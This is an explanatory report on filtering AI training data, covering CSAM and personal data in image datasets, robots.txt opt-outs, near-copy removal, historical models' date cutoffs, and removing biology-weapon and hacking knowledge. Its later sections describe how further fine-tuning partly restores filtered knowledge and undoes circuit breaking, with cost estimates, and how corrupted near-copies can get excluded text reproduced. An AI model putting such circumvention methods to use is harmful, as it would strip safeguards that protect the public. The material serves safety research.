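Audits of public image datasets have found personal data that these methods missed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), by Hong and colleagues, examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. The sample contained thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences, birth certificates and credit cards, and more than 800 job application documents such as CVs. CommonPool's makers had used software to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated from their sample that it had missed about 102 million faces in the whole collection.

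Sexual images of children are the only type of content about minors with an established method of removal. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep lists of images that trained analysts have confirmed as illegal. The lists store each image as a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that others can check for the image without possessing it. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so they catch altered copies that a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes, would miss.

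David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used these lists in 2023 to audit LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion captioned images that developers had used to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. He began with images that LAION's own classifier had rated very likely unsafe and compared them with the known hashes. He then searched for images that resembled the matches and used another classifier to find material missing from the lists. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

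LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had compared the links and image hashes in its collection with lists from the two child protection organisations and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links. That number is an upper estimate of the illegal images still online, because many of the links no longer worked. It is a poor guide to how many illegal images the collection originally contained.

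Matching wrongly flags very few images, because a person has already judged every image on the list. But it cannot find images that no analyst has seen, including new abuse material and much of what circulates privately. Classifiers can flag such images but make more errors, and researchers cannot check the results by looking, since viewing or keeping the material is a crime in most countries. Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images.

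Hash matching also doesn't remove ordinary pictures of children. In 2024 Human Rights Watch looked at fewer than 0.0001% of the images in LAION-5B and found 170 photos of Brazilian children, some with names in the caption or web address. Many came from family blogs and from videos with few views. These photos were legal, so no list of illegal images would include them. A filter could remove them only by estimating the age of everyone pictured. Even an image generator trained on a dataset cleaned that thoroughly could still produce abuse material, by combining what it had learned separately about children and adult sexual content.

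## Excluding websites and periods of time

Websites and periods of time are the easiest categories to exclude, because a program can check an address or a date without reading the text. Web crawls record each page's address, and library catalogues give a date for most scanned books and newspapers. Neither check requires the kind of estimate needed to decide whether a photograph shows a child. These exclusions go wrong because the same text often exists at other addresses, and because a catalogue date may not apply to everything in the document.

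### Blocklists and opt-outs

A developer can compile its own list of sites to exclude. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers listed news outlets, broadcasters, book publishers and scientific journals, including bbc.co.uk, penguin.co.uk and nature.com. They removed every page from the listed sites before training. They also used patterns and a classifier to score text for copyright risk, and removed any text that scored above a threshold.

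With an opt-out, the site makes the choice, usually by naming crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot in its robots.txt file. Newer signals specify a purpose instead of a crawler, for example "ai-train=no". Neither stops a crawler that ignores it, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, calls robots.txt "a preference signal".

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million working sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Those rates are probably too low, because the addresses came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of the Slovak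 sites on the Common Crawl list.

Most of the gap between Germany and the Czech Republic comes from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. In August or September 2026, it added a line against AI training to its default template, which accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Lawenda found that opt-outs a platform sets by default appear on 60% to 95% of its sites, while those an owner must switch on appear on at most 2.1%. Many opt-outs therefore reflect a platform's decision, and many sites without an opt-out may belong to people who never considered the question. Site owners also often don't hold the rights to the work they publish. For example, a novelist whose story appears in an online magazine can't edit the magazine's robots.txt.

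Counting sites understates how much text is affected, since popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. *terms.txt* reports that the share of tokens in large web corpora that AI crawlers were restricted from collecting rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% a year later, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites.

Sites that opt out by naming crawlers can still end up in training data, because a rule against GPTBot does not apply to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and anyone can train on what Common Crawl collects. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that opted out this way, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. A developer that trains on Common Crawl and wants to respect the remaining sites' opt-outs has to check each site's robots.txt itself.

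### What stays in the data after an opt-out

A developer that uses robots.txt to decide which websites to exclude has to check those files again later. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but its archive goes back to 2008, so a publisher that blocked crawlers in 2023 still has years of articles in the older snapshots.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed the pages of every site whose robots.txt blocked the crawlers on their list as of January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%.

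They then searched for text from the *New York Times*, one of the sites they had removed. The share of documents that had a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens in common with a page from nytimes.com had fallen by only a quarter, from 0.354% before the removal to 0.267% after it. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. Matches are hard to interpret, however. In the same search for text from Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%, but Medical Xpress had itself republished the matching text from elsewhere, so removing those matches would have deleted the originals.

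Fan and colleagues also trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one on the full data and one on the data that respected opt-outs. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first scored 42.5% and the second 42.8%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well, whether or not they had opted out, cut about another 4% of tokens and gave an average of 42.6%. Scores did not fall even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news should help most. Fan and colleagues think the model learned the same facts from republished articles and other sources.

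This is good news for a developer that wants to respect opt-outs, but it also suggests that the opt-outs kept rather little information out of the model. The model trained on the reduced data correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 factual questions about *New York Times* articles, compared with 28.9% for the other model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the models were given the start of an article, the longest passage reproduced word for word was about 8% shorter on average for the model trained on the reduced data.

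The model trained on the reduced data did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Adding those sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a second test of health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. The second gain is less certain, because adding blocked mathematics and science pages in place of the medical sites also raised that score, by 1.1 points. The other additions changed the PubMedQA score by at most 0.2 points. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score.

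No study from 2026 appears to have repeated this measurement, so the near-zero general loss has been shown only for small models and the opt-outs of January 2025. Larger models might lose more, because they can learn more of the rare details that only one publisher has.

### How close a copy has to be

A developer that wants to remove the copies as well needs a test for what counts as one. Most such tests break text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and compare the sets of n-grams in two documents, A and B. Two common measures are:

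- Jaccard similarity = n-grams in both A and B / n-grams in either.
- Containment of A in B = n-grams in both A and B / n-grams in A.

Suppose a 4,000-word page reprints a 400-word article in full. If no five-word run repeats within the page, the article has 396 such runs and the page has 3,996, including all of the article's. Their Jaccard similarity is 396 / 3,996, or about 0.1. Programs that remove duplicates often require 0.8, so they would keep the page. Containment, the share of the article's runs that appear in the page, is 1 and would reveal the copy. But a developer can calculate it only if it has the article, and one that obeyed the opt-out from the start never collected it.

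Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. After removing duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and found that 51 were still at least 90% contained in the training data. Some were copies of the same newspaper issue catalogued under two adjacent library numbers, with a similarity of about 0.75, which is below the threshold. Neither Jaccard similarity nor containment reliably matches two editions of a book when one is a faulty machine reading in the old spelling and the other is a clean modern transcription, because they share few five-word runs.

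*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of how much such near-copies matter. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did so for 151,598 documents, giving the team that many 50-token sequences to remove.

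They counted a sequence as a member of the dataset if it shared at least one n-gram with any document in it. To remove the sequences, they moved a 50-token window along the dataset and deleted the window wherever it shared an n-gram with one of them. With n = 50, this deletes only exact copies of a whole sequence, while with n = 5, a match of five tokens is enough to delete the window. They then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same prompts.

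Removing exact copies deleted only 0.05% of the text, and the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. Filters with n = 20 and n = 10 deleted 0.6% and 1.6% of the text, and the model completed fewer sequences. The filter with n = 5 deleted 31% of the text, and the model still completed about 1% of the sequences, or roughly 1,500.

Two of the sequences that survived exact removal came from pages of a genealogy website, one about the Irish McSweeney family and one about the English Ragsdale family. Apart from the names and nationalities, the wording was almost the same. A model that has seen many such pages can fill in the McSweeney version without having seen it. Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the data for every surviving sequence they looked up, so the model had not composed the text from unrelated material.

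No value of n separates copies from all other text. A large n misses any version with a few words changed. A small n deletes ordinary phrases along with the copies, and it still can't stop a model from completing text that follows an obvious pattern, such as a list counting upwards in Roman numerals. Those completions are harmless, since a model can produce them without having memorised anything.

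Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the definition. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some they replaced tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes how a model divides the text into tokens. After fine-tuning on versions with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the originals exactly. Cutting a text into short pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. They conclude that a better measure of overlap would not be enough, because a definition of membership also has to account for how the data was produced.

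Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that a model had already memorised, so the 40% does not mean that a model would reproduce 40% of an excluded website. Models mostly memorise text that occurs many times, such as standard notices and templates, and would be much less likely to reproduce an ordinary article that appeared only on an excluded site. For the same type of sequence, though, the result may be worse in larger datasets. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact-removal test with 1,000 sequences and 210 billion tokens of training data, and the model still completed 74.4% of the sequences, although the paper's appendix gives the figure only as above 60%. Larger datasets probably contain more near-copies, but the two experiments also differed in their models and text.

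These results also matter for unlearning. Researchers usually treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal that unlearning should match, but even that model may still produce the excluded text.

### Models that stop at a date

A date rule seems safer from copies, since a text published in 1913 cannot contain an article from 1950. An ordinary model's stated cutoff is only the latest date in its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge often ends at a different date, which varies by source. Ai2 (2025), whose Olmo models the study used, explains that recent web crawls contain old versions of pages and that deduplication programs miss near-copies. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. These differences are a problem for a developer who wants current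 knowledge, but they don't violate a rule that excludes later text.

Models trained only on historical text test that rule properly, because any knowledge of later events must come from a mistake. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It reports that later facts can get in when a modern document has the wrong date in the catalogue, or when an old book is a later edition with a new introduction or footnotes, so the date is correct for the book but not for all of its text.

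The developers wrote a classifier that looked for anachronistic n-grams and removed the documents containing them, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer AI systems that transcribe scanned pages are another risk, because they sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page.

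Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*, which describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits. To train the model later to follow instructions, they used answers built from passages in old documents. Each answer used only words from its passage and a short list of others, such as "the" and "this". Answers written by a modern model, like those used for GPT-1900, another historical model, could have introduced modern facts or style.

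To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and had a modern model judge whether each answer contained correct information beyond the question. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (tuned for conversation) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
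| TypewriterLM (tuned on 287,860 examples) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The test found few leaks, about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. But it can detect a leak only if the model can recall its training data. Mr. Chatterbox recalls almost nothing even from its own period, so its 0.1% isn't evidence of cleaner data. The test also covers only events that the modern model could recall, and it can't detect subtler leaks such as later social attitudes.

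Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's correct answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials. The catalogue's main date for a single book was the year it was printed, but for a journal it could be the year the series began. The 1960s volumes of a journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass the filter.

Kocur carried out the most detailed audit before training. One check of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

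Kocur also searched all 298,102 documents for words that should not appear before 1919. "Stalin" could not serve as a marker because it was a surname in the press in 1914. Dates also caused false alarms. An encyclopedia appeared to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. For unreliable markers such as "internet", Kocur also required the document to mostly use a spelling that became standard in 1918. Spelling alone would not have been a reliable marker, because many newspapers had adopted the newer form decades earlier.

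The audit removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero, and the number containing "copyright" fell from 641 to zero. The filter deleted every document containing either word, so these zeros are little evidence of whether other leaks remain. Reading the borderline cases turned up one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920.

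After training, Kocur checked the catalogue of Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library that had supplied about 1% of the documents, and found 90 texts that were certainly too late for the corpus. The library classifies works by literary period, which does not give the date of a translation. Seventy-nine of the texts were translations still in copyright, and eleven were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The 90 texts made up 0.04% of the corpus, or at most 0.38% if every doubtful text from the library is counted. A word search would probably have missed them, since a translation of an old novel is unlikely to mention Hitler or the internet.

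## Removing dangerous biology and hacking material from language models

A page's address or date does not show whether its contents would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, so a developer who wants to exclude these subjects has to judge the text itself. The most detailed public test of such an exclusion covers biology and appears in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. They trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data and kept everything else equal, so the filter probably caused any large difference in the models' knowledge.

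The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a much briefer comparison on hacking for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The filtering had a smaller effect, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which the company wanted the model to keep.

### The keyword list and the classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from papers that the makers of WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, had already labelled as relevant. They gave 15,231 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight language model, and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also compared the papers with others on general biology, and kept a term only if the weapons-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. This left 6,178 terms.

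Only documents with two or more listed terms went to the second stage, a small ModernBERT-Large classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Fewer than one in ten documents reached this stage. The classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece exceeded the threshold.

The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which are all common in ordinary medical writing. A hospital's page about a vaccine could easily contain two of them. The classifier was meant to keep such pages in the training data, but the researchers used it less than the design suggests. In pretraining, the two filters they tested most thoroughly both removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of all documents (about 35 million out of 410 million).

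The two filters differed only in midtraining. The "strong filter" again used only the list and removed 9.36% of documents. The "weak filter" restored flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, and removed 4.96%. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had rated harmless.

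Filtering added little computation to training. Using both stages throughout would take 0.83% as much computation as training one of the models, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% was for writing practice documents for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Searching for words takes so little computation that the researchers left it out of the calculation. The same filter would probably add proportionally less computation for a larger model, because the small classifier needs the same amount to read a document regardless of the size of the model being trained.

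### The models and the repaired test

The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and had modest abilities. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to reach that total. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model got half of WMDP's biology questions right, then used the rest of their budget to train more versions. Pretraining cost $476,000 in total.

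Random guessing on WMDP gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. This can happen because correct answers often need extra words to be strictly true, which makes them longer than the wrong ones. For example, a question might ask what makes bread rise and offer the answers "salt", "heat", "flour" and "yeast ferments sugars and releases carbon dioxide, which stretches the dough". Someone who has never baked would choose the last one.

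The researchers then gave three other language models the possible answers without the questions. These models scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do well on WMDP while knowing very little about weapons-related biology, which would make any filter look less effective than it was.

O'Brien and colleagues repaired the test in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without being shown the question, which left 868 "robust" questions. Second, they made a version that presents each answer to the model separately. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has only 1,076 questions because it leaves out those with answers, such as "all of the above", that make sense only beside the others.

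The main results were:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
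| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, and the unfiltered model scored 18 points above. By this measure, the filters removed between two fifths and half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, compared with about a third in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

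The two measures may differ because the robust questions still contain clues. The published scores imply that the three models given only the answers would get between 27% and 34% of the 868 remaining questions right. Some of the filtered models' 34% or 35% could come from those clues, and some from general biology, which the filters were meant to leave in place. Scoring each answer separately is a better measure of what the models learned about the excluded subject.

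The researchers also tested whether the filters had lowered scores by removing exam-like text, leaving the models less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the average of the four general tests from 56.1% to 55.5%, and the weak filter raised it to 57.9%. Nearly all of that rise comes from LAMBADA, and much of it is probably noise, because the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on that test in another measurement. The researchers also prepared one MMLU score without biology and another for school and college biology only. Both leave out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP,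 so neither would show a loss of legitimate knowledge in those subjects.

### Teaching the filtered models the missing subject

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the WMDP papers, a severe test because the exam questions came from the same collection. They trained the models for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. By their estimate, this was more than ten times the further training that safeguards added to a finished model had withstood. In a blog post about the study, they report that every model's score rose but that the filtered models remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one.

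The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, and the filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology did not change. The same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject. Companies often fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, so they could remove this kind of safeguard by accident.

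Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe the outcome differently. They write that recovering the performance that filtering removed takes up to 10,000 steps, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They base this on O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and did not repeat it on a language model. Seven of *Deep Ignorance*'s ten authors also worked at the institute, so the two accounts do not come from rival groups.

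The two accounts conflict on whether the filtered models caught up. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the experiment and are the better source, say the models did not. They call a filter tamper-resistant if the model still scores below the unfiltered one after the further training. Their phrase "up to 10,000 steps" refers to where they stopped, though it is easy to misread as the amount needed for a full recovery. The $100 therefore seems to be the price of a partial reversal. A full one would cost more, though perhaps not much more, since they write that a few thousand extra steps would add very little to the cost.

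The $100 figure is based on the length of the further training, which O'Brien and colleagues report took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs, and estimate that one run of the most thorough kind took close to ten chip-hours, which comes to $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours instead, one run would use 34 chip-hours and cost $170. The lower figure is more likely, because the computation for one such run would take about nine chip-hours at the speed the researchers reached in pretraining. Either way, a run used a tiny fraction of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours it took to train each model in the first place.

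### Whether good data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is no obstacle, since someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more. They argue that the attacker's difficulty is finding good training material. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, so the researchers suggest that a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. Dangerous material should be even harder to assemble, because WMDP was designed to be fairly harmless. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the text that their filter had removed.

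The $200,000 is only a loose guide to what an attacker would have to spend, because it also paid for the exam questions and for work on other subjects, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. The argument is stronger for the knowledge needed to turn a published result into a working weapon, much of which is unwritten. But the experiment did not measure that knowledge, so it can't show how well a filter would protect it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the success of training on it is not well understood.

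Maiwald and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, concede nearly the same point. Their $100 figure applies only if a suitable dataset is already available, which they say may not always be true, and they note that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. So both groups accept that reversing the filter is cheap for someone who has the right text and knows how to use it. They differ mainly on how many such people they expect there to be.

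Experts are the most likely to have the text needed to reverse the filtering, but they need the model's help least. Novices would gain more from the model but would struggle to choose the right papers. Filtering is therefore more useful than the price of reversing it suggests, as long as each person has to reverse it alone. With an open-weight model, however, one capable person could restore the knowledge and share the resulting model for everyone else to download.

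### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning about a subject without making it any worse at interpreting a text on that subject. This explains why the filtered models scored close to normal on the open-book test, which supplied the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer with it. The filtered models performed much as this design would predict for a non-expert.

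How worrying this is depends on how much a model adds to the documents. The researchers point out that if a model can find dangerous material with a search tool, its user could use the same tool directly, so the model's help may be limited. That is a fair point about questions with one-line answers, but it is less reassuring for a long task, where a model could read hundreds of papers, explain them to someone without the training to follow them, and notice where two of them disagree.

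Circuit breaking did stop models from using a passage they were given, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. Every combination failed when the researchers both trained a model further on the subject and gave it the relevant passage.

### Replacing facts with false ones

O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false information, since a model with confident false beliefs about a subject might be even harder to misuse than one with no knowledge of it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text drastically, with repeated references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these papers into the models' midtraining data.

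The false papers slightly slowed the models' learning of the subject in later training, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other measures, they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology writing helped the models spot likely answers, even though its facts were wrong. They also generated each false paper separately, so the papers may have contradicted one another and left the model with no consistent false belief. They found no convincing evidence that adding false papers works better than filtering alone.

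### A boundary taken from an existing test

O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP benchmark as their target instead of drawing their own line between dangerous and acceptable biology. They write that defining this line usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit, and that "we do not confront this challenge here". WMDP's biology questions cover six areas, including dual-use virology, the history of bioterrorism, and viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

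As a result, the terms on the keyword list, many of the classifier's examples, the text for the further training and the exam questions all came from the same collection of papers. This is a sensible way to find out whether filtering can work at all, because it is clear what the filter should remove, and anyone can check whether the model can still answer questions about it. But a filter built from the same papers as the exam is bound to suit that exam. If WMDP leaves out a dangerous subject, the keyword list would probably miss it too, and the omission would not show up in the scores.

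The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can remove a subject once someone has defined it with thousands of labelled examples. A developer worried about actual weapons would have to produce those examples and decide, for instance, whether to keep a paper that explains why a vaccine has stopped working against a new strain of a virus. Vaccine designers need that paper, but it also describes how a virus can escape immunity.

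### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering succeeds with scientific knowledge because the answer to a specialised question in biology may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work it out. Breaking into software depends less on rare facts. Someone looking for a flaw reads the program, works out how it will handle input its author didn't expect, and tests that input. A programmer tracking down a crash does much the same. A developer can delete hacking guides and reports of past attacks, but removing the ability to read code closely would leave the model of little use as a programming assistant.

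According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Anything the model had learned about security in pretraining presumably remained.

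Moonshot AI measured the effect of the removals with its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model receives the source code, a copy of the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the removals solved 90.5% (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On the same benchmark, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

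The filtering doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model gained nearly 48 points with the removals and would have gained 57 without them.

The benchmark may also be too small to establish even that. All four scores match the percentages for solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21 tasks. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could produce the same four percentages, but only by coincidence. If there are 21 tasks, the filtered and unfiltered versions differ by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Removing security data quite plausibly reduces hacking ability, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much.

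The benchmark also resembles the open-book test in biology, since the model is given the source code. A model that can reason about unfamiliar code can therefore do well without remembering much about past attacks. Moonshot AI tried to preserve that reasoning ability, so one would expect filtering to have a limited effect here. A test of remembered facts about hacking might have shown a larger effect.

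The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making a model that can't hack. Maier reports its claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A model that solves 81% of the tasks can meet that standard because the standard is relative to other models. On the company's own scores, the released model is slightly behind DeepSeek's, while the unfiltered version would have been slightly ahead. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Regulation may have been another reason for caution. AsiaOne notes that the week before, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI.

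Moonshot AI has since released the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Anyone with enough hardware can now train the model on the kind of security material that the company left out, and the 81.0% figure does not account for such retraining. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so retraining it would cost far more than retraining the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, but an attacker might need less training because the released model can already do most of the tasks.

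No outside group appears to have published a measurement of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The closest is an assessment of its predecessor by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart within NIST, which NIST published in July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It was also well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, although NIST notes that its safeguards allowed it to help with such work. These results are a poor guide to K3.1 Pro, which solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's benchmark.

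## Cutting at the level of documents, tokens or model parts

Most of the filters described so far keep or remove whole documents. A strict filter may discard a long, otherwise harmless article because of one dangerous paragraph, which loses a lot of good text. A more lenient filter keeps the whole article, including the dangerous paragraph, and a model can learn from short passages. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

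In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and measured how often documents mix medical and non-medical text. Only about 23% of the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing those documents would discard about as much non-medical text as medical text.

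Developers can filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They can also keep all the data, steer what the model learns from the dangerous part into a few of its weights, and delete those weights after training.

### Hiding medical words from a model

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They wanted to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, a related and harmless subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu. Their definition of medicine, based mostly on medical exam topics, includes virology, immunology and neurology but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

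Researchers have tried two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking ignores the model's errors in predicting flagged tokens, so training doesn't adjust the weights to correct them. The tokens stay in the input, so in "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch" the model still uses "catheter" to predict "before", and may learn something about the word from the text around it. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. This keeps the word out of the input but leaves gaps in the sentences the model learns from.

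Both methods need a label for every token, and nobody had a large collection of text labelled that finely. Rathi and Radford made one using an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

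A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it four standard deviations more strongly than average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that triggered at least one of the features, until no more tokens qualified. This labelled the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only its last word.

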